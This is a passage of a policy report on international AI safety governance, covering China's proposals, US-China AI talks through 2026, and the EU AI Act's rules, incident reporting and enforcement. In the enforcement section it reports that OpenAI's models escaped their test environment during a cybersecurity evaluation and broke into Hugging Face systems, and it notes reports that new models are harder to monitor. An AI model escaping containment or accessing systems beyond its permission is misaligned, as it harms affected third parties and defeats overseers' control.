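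The resemblance is partial. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. It linked existing bodies, with Tsinghua University at the centre, and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Some members, such as Shanghai AI Laboratory, already ran their own tests, including on whether models would help with dangerous chemicals. The association's exact relationship with the government was unclear.

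According to Singer and colleagues, the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley helped make frontier safety a legitimate subject for policy in China, though a lower priority than economic growth. They also considered China's willingness to discuss these risks outside the United Nations significant. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and the combination of AI and biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. These warnings went well beyond the content checks in the 2023 draft.

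China also pursued the international body that Wu had mentioned. In late 2025 Xi repeated a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, though there were still few details, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Draft Chinese export rules issued in October 2026 would set easier terms for technology that the organisation's members share with each other.

### Government talks with the United States

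Wu offered dialogue "with all sides", but talks with Washington did not follow immediately. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official recalled that China first gave the idea "essentially a cold shoulder", partly because of the export controls. China changed its mind after concluding that the world expected the two powers to lead and that talking carried little risk.

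The two governments met in May 2024, and later that year agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. They held no more formal talks on AI risks before Trump visited China in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted the talks to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors. The Chinese announcement did not include an agenda.

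Chinese scholars also wanted limited talks, but on equal terms. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested narrower work, such as exchanges on testing and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept risk assessments "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against restricting open models in the name of security and against a closed club of a few technological powers. Her conditions closely match Wu's requests at Bletchley.

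The first session took place in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to the White House as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence.

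Neither the American nor the Chinese government agreed to slow down. Several heads of American companies had asked for a slower pace that month, but China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue there would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Wu had used the same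 phrase three years earlier. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

These results favour Trager's view more than Drexel's, since the rivals did agree on narrow subjects. But the agreements are mostly principles and channels of communication, and the two-year gap shows how easily the talks can stop. In 2026, McGuire took a position close to Drexel's in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, arguing that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on safety and that Washington should combine a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure" through export controls.

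### Export controls and open models in 2026

By the time Trump visited China in May 2026, he had announced that companies could sell certain chips there. Meanwhile, a US House committee advanced a bill to tighten controls on chip-making equipment, according to Fudan University. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remained unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to better relations.

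Wu's call for open release has had more success. Chinese developers were behind in 2023, but by December 2026 they made the strongest openly released models. Webster (2026) observed in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot offer cheaper, customisable alternatives to the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic. China therefore now has a commercial as well as a diplomatic reason to defend open release.

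The safety problem has grown as the models have become more capable. Hall (2026) argued in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the models' popularity exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer's control. Some Chinese companies have become more careful. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot made its Kimi model less able to carry out cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. In a July 2026 speech, Xi urged countries to "encourage open source and openness" but also to ensure "security and controllability". Webster concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

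On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry and Wu's former ministry proposed that China impose its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models, AI agents and AI chip design. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to state media, gives the details in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What is the 'Chinese AI ban' about?"). China would ban the export of models trained on the state's most sensitive data and require a licence for those trained on other important data. Other criteria include more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, more than two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a place among the world's ten most capable models.

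Open releases would get automatic licences, and technology already in the public domain would fall outside the rules. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered under an interim procedure and released models openly. Yuyuan Tantian defended openness partly on safety grounds, arguing that testing a model costs far less than training one, so open release lets many more researchers find its faults. Companies would still need the state's permission, even if it came quickly, for the open release that Wu had urged worldwide. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing was not shutting off the flow of models but was "making clear that it can".

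## The European Union and other delegations: binding rules, incident reports and a voice for more countries

The EU was negotiating the final text of the AI Act, a general law on AI, when Jourová and von der Leyen came to Bletchley. Both argued there that companies' voluntary promises were useful but not enough. The Commission published von der Leyen's remarks to the closed sessions "as prepared", so her spoken words may have differed slightly.

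### Lessons from the atom, aviation and cybersecurity

In the first session, von der Leyen said that she did not know how close machines were to reasoning, but that experience with older technologies could guide governments (*Remarks of President von der Leyen*, 2023).

She started with atomic energy. Quantum physics led to both nuclear power and the bomb, and she concluded from this that independent scientists are essential. She said they need the resources to evaluate the risks of AI and the freedom to "call out those risks". The example supports her conclusion only loosely, because she did not explain how independent scientists would have changed the history of the bomb.

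She said flying became very safe because the aviation industry learned systematically from its mistakes. It makes every error public, investigates it, publishes the results and follows up the recommendations. People in aviation regard reporting an error as responsible, not as a failure. She wanted AI safety standards that the whole world would accept in the same way.

Von der Leyen used cybersecurity to show the value of speed, since organisations that share alerts can stop the worst attacks from spreading. She added that "complex algorithms can never be exhaustively tested", so developers must above all act quickly when problems occur, both before and after release. Sunak's plans relied heavily on testing, but von der Leyen also wanted a system for handling problems the tests missed.

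### The four pillars

In September 2023 von der Leyen had proposed a global panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. ANSA (2023) reported that she also recalled a warning by AI developers and academics about "the risk of extinction from AI". She did not mention extinction at Bletchley. In the second session, on concrete steps, she said the debate since then had made it clearer what was needed, and proposed a framework with four pillars:

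1. Independent scientists who can evaluate AI systems, with public funding and access to the best supercomputers.
2. Internationally accepted procedures and standards for testing AI safety.
3. A standard procedure for reporting and following up every significant incident caused by errors or misuse of AI.
4. An international system of alerts from "trusted flaggers".

She did not define "trusted flaggers". In the EU's Digital Services Act, the term means expert organisations that report illegal content, and online platforms must handle their reports first.

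The third pillar was narrower than the aviation example. It covered "significant" incidents instead of every error, and von der Leyen did not call for publishing the reports. Publication would matter more for AI than for flying in one respect, because an air crash is hard to hide, but often only the developer knows that a model has misbehaved in a laboratory.

She also said that, as a general rule, companies' responsibility should grow with a model's capability and risks. But public authorities are ultimately responsible for people's safety, she said, so they need binding rules and powers to intervene "as a complement and backstop to self regulation". A European AI Office would enforce the rules for the most advanced models in all 27 member states. It would also contribute to standards, act on alerts and cooperate with the new British and American institutes.

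Jourová had made a similar case at the opening plenary. According to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics, she called for "smart regulations combined with voluntary commitments" and urged other countries to sign up to the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) states that eleven guiding principles accompany the code.

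Jourová called the choice between present and future risks "a false debate". She said rules for the risks people face today would also help with more uncertain ones later. Her argument is plausible for incident reporting or an enforcement body, which governments can use for many kinds of harm. It is less convincing for technical rules, since a law on software that sorts job applications does not help anyone test AI systems for bioweapons risks.

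### Was it too early to legislate?

A week before the summit, Sunak said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that Britain would choose "not to rush to regulate". He explained that Britain would always presume in favour of innovation, and asked how governments could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He agreed with the Commission that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but wanted to build the government's ability to test models before regulating.

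Von der Leyen answered the point about innovation by comparing regulation to guardrails on a motorway, which she said are not barriers because they let traffic proceed safely. She also said the AI Act would regulate only the high risks. She did not directly address the argument that governments should fully understand AI before legislating, but her remark about testing suggests a reply. If nobody can ever test a complex system completely, a government that waits for full understanding may never legislate. A duty to report incidents also requires less foresight than rules on how to build a model.

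However, the EU's experience gave Sunak's objection some support. The Commission had begun its work on AI policy before ChatGPT appeared, and negotiators were still adding provisions on generative AI. The EU had not yet agreed the rules that von der Leyen was recommending, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted reports that disagreements over foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, threatened to derail the whole law.

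The closed discussions were more favourable to regulation than Sunak's speech. According to the UK government's summary, multiple participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing, and someone suggested that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe. The summary does not name these participants. A roundtable chaired by Donelan, Sunak's technology secretary, concluded that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace regulation.

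### What other governments asked for

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, was closer to the Commission than to Sunak on when to regulate. He told the plenary that governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation on social media, which had led to toxicity, misinformation and "weaponisation". He did not want to repeat this with AI, according to ThePrint's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023). He wanted platforms to be more accountable for harm to users, but did not describe a particular law. He also called AI "the next big opportunity".

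Adolfo Urso, Italy's minister for enterprises, asked for binding rules on "complex systems". In the Italian remarks that Business24 published, he said such rules should require risks to be analysed in advance, make clear who is responsible, and protect privacy and intellectual property. As examples, he cited the EU's work and Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force.

Meloni, Urso's prime minister, was more concerned with AI's effect on work. According to Il Globo, she planned a conference during Italy's G7 presidency in 2024 on how to make AI help people instead of replacing them. In June 2024, G7 leaders announced an action plan for AI in the workplace, according to the Council of the EU's timeline of AI summits.

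Canada and Singapore chaired the roundtables on the two risks that most concerned the hosts. The UK government's summaries of these sessions describe what each group discussed, not Canadian or Singaporean policy. The group on misuse, chaired by Canada's Champagne, concluded that the best models of 2023 made it "slightly easier" for less skilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. It expected the danger to grow and wanted governments to add to the companies' safeguards, especially through testing.

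Teo's group on loss of control found that existing models posed no existential risk, since they needed human prompting and generally failed at long plans. It could not rule out such a risk from later models. The group therefore considered tighter restrictions on some frontier development, or "even a pause", but noted that these would work only if governments could stop bad actors from evading them.

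France and South Korea mainly offered to continue the talks. A spokesperson for the French presidency welcomed work on the risks that "certain Frontier AI models could cause" and said France would host the next in-person summit. The South Korean government stressed multilateral cooperation and agreed to co-host a smaller virtual meeting before then. Both statements appeared in the UK government's announcement of the Bletchley Declaration, and neither included a position on binding law.

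### Who should have a say

Chandrasekhar also said that a "coalition of nations", rather than one or two countries, should shape the institutions that regulate technology. His argument resembled Wu's request for more representation of developing countries, but India could direct it at China as well as the United States. India was due to discuss cooperation among "like-minded nations" on the second day, but was not part of that day's testing agreement.

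Other participants pointed out that many developing countries have limited access to the chips, data and software needed to build AI, but will feel its effects anyway. Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, with other partners, announced an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa. The programme offered money and expertise, but not the share in decisions that Chandrasekhar and Wu wanted.

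### A different emphasis in Paris

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and it came into force in August 2024. By the Paris summit in February 2025, von der Leyen's priorities had changed. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), she said that earlier summits had laid the groundwork for AI safety but that this one was about action, by which she mostly meant investment.

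In Paris, von der Leyen announced €50 billion on top of €150 billion pledged by investors and industry, and promised very large computing centres modelled on the CERN physics laboratory. She had offered Europe's supercomputers to "start-ups and testers" at Bletchley, but now described them as a resource for start-ups and scientists to "forge the AI we need". She defended the AI Act as one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, but immediately promised to "cut red tape". She did not mention incident reports, alerts or testing standards.

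Other leaders went further in the same direction. French president Emmanuel Macron said Europe would simplify its rules and needed to "resynchronize with the rest of the world", according to Eunews (2025). JD Vance, the American vice president, made a much stronger form of Sunak's argument about innovation. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", as Computer Weekly reported.

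The Commission also withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law. The withdrawal weakened von der Leyen's demand for "traceable corporate responsibility", because regulators' fines do not compensate victims.

### What the AI Act requires, and when

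The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Its separate rules for general-purpose models put von der Leyen's principle of growing responsibility into law. Developers have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test these models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

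A voluntary code of practice helps companies show that they comply. Some of them objected that signing it would hinder innovation, according to Marques da Silva (2025), in *Will regulation make the EU the most trusted power in AI?*

The law applies in stages, and an amendment called the AI Omnibus changed some of the dates. The table combines accounts from the Commission and the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

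| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties; labels for chatbots and deepfakes |
| December 2026 | A ban, added by the Omnibus, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material |
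| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The delays do not change the rules for frontier models. The Commission can now act against a frontier developer more than a year before the main rules on hiring or credit decisions apply, which seems at odds with Jourová's advice to address present risks first.

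### The AI Office begins enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a developer €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that refusing a request for information is itself an offence. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

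A serious incident had already occurred by then. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Teo's group had described AI systems as easy to control, but that description no longer fit these models.

Accounts differ on how well the EU's reporting duty worked. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) states that OpenAI also disclosed the break-in to the AI Office. Both accounts can be true if the blog post came first.

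Bastians and Herbosch consider the incident reportable under the Act, but warn that future ones may not be. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. An escape that caused no such harm could therefore fall outside the definition, even though von der Leyen wanted developers to learn from errors of this kind.

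Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called the EU's rules adequate for dealing with rogue AI agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how many there were and how they affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

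An open letter from The Future Society and other groups, which Uuk summarises, urged EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and use the full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Until it can, the law only partly solves the problem of companies assessing themselves.

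### A renewed call for international rules

In her annual address in September 2026, von der Leyen returned to the subject of AI safety. She called for "pacing" the development of frontier models and promised closer cooperation with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

Six days later she joined leaders and ministers from 21 countries in a statement that went further than the Bletchley Declaration. They called for mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore signed, but the United States, China, Britain,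 France, Japan and India did not. Without the United States and China, the two largest developers of frontier models, the signatories cannot make such a system work worldwide.

The Commission hopes this will change. Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, reports that Virkkunen argued the United States was reaching similar protections through its courts and state laws. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with American lawmakers, though she expected it to take time.

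### Which pillars exist

Independent scientists now have a formal role, but only some of the means von der Leyen wanted for them. The AI Act created a Scientific Panel to advise the AI Office. More than 30 countries and intergovernmental bodies support the International AI Safety Report, which a lead writer compared to the IPCC's work, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). The report is close to von der Leyen's original proposal, but it reviews existing research, and neither its writers nor the panel can independently confirm everything a developer says about its models.

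The testing standards are incomplete. The international network of safety institutes works on testing methods. At Seoul in 2024, the EU and about 20 countries committed to developing shared risk thresholds, according to Agence Europe. Slides from Dansk Standard's *AI Governance and Standards Summit* (2025) show that European standards bodies were still writing the technical standards for the AI Act in November 2025, building on international ones where possible. The September 2026 statement includes another call for governments to coordinate common standards, so there is still no set that all the main AI powers accept.

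Incident reporting has progressed furthest, because EU law requires it and provides for fines for non-compliance. The EU system differs from the aviation system von der Leyen described because the Act does not require the AI Office to publish each report or investigate every error.

The alert system exists only within Europe. The Scientific Panel can formally warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, and the Commission has opened channels for whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on other developers' models. No international network connects these channels to other governments. The incident channel that China and the United States agreed in September 2026 is the nearest equivalent between major powers, but the EU is not part of it.
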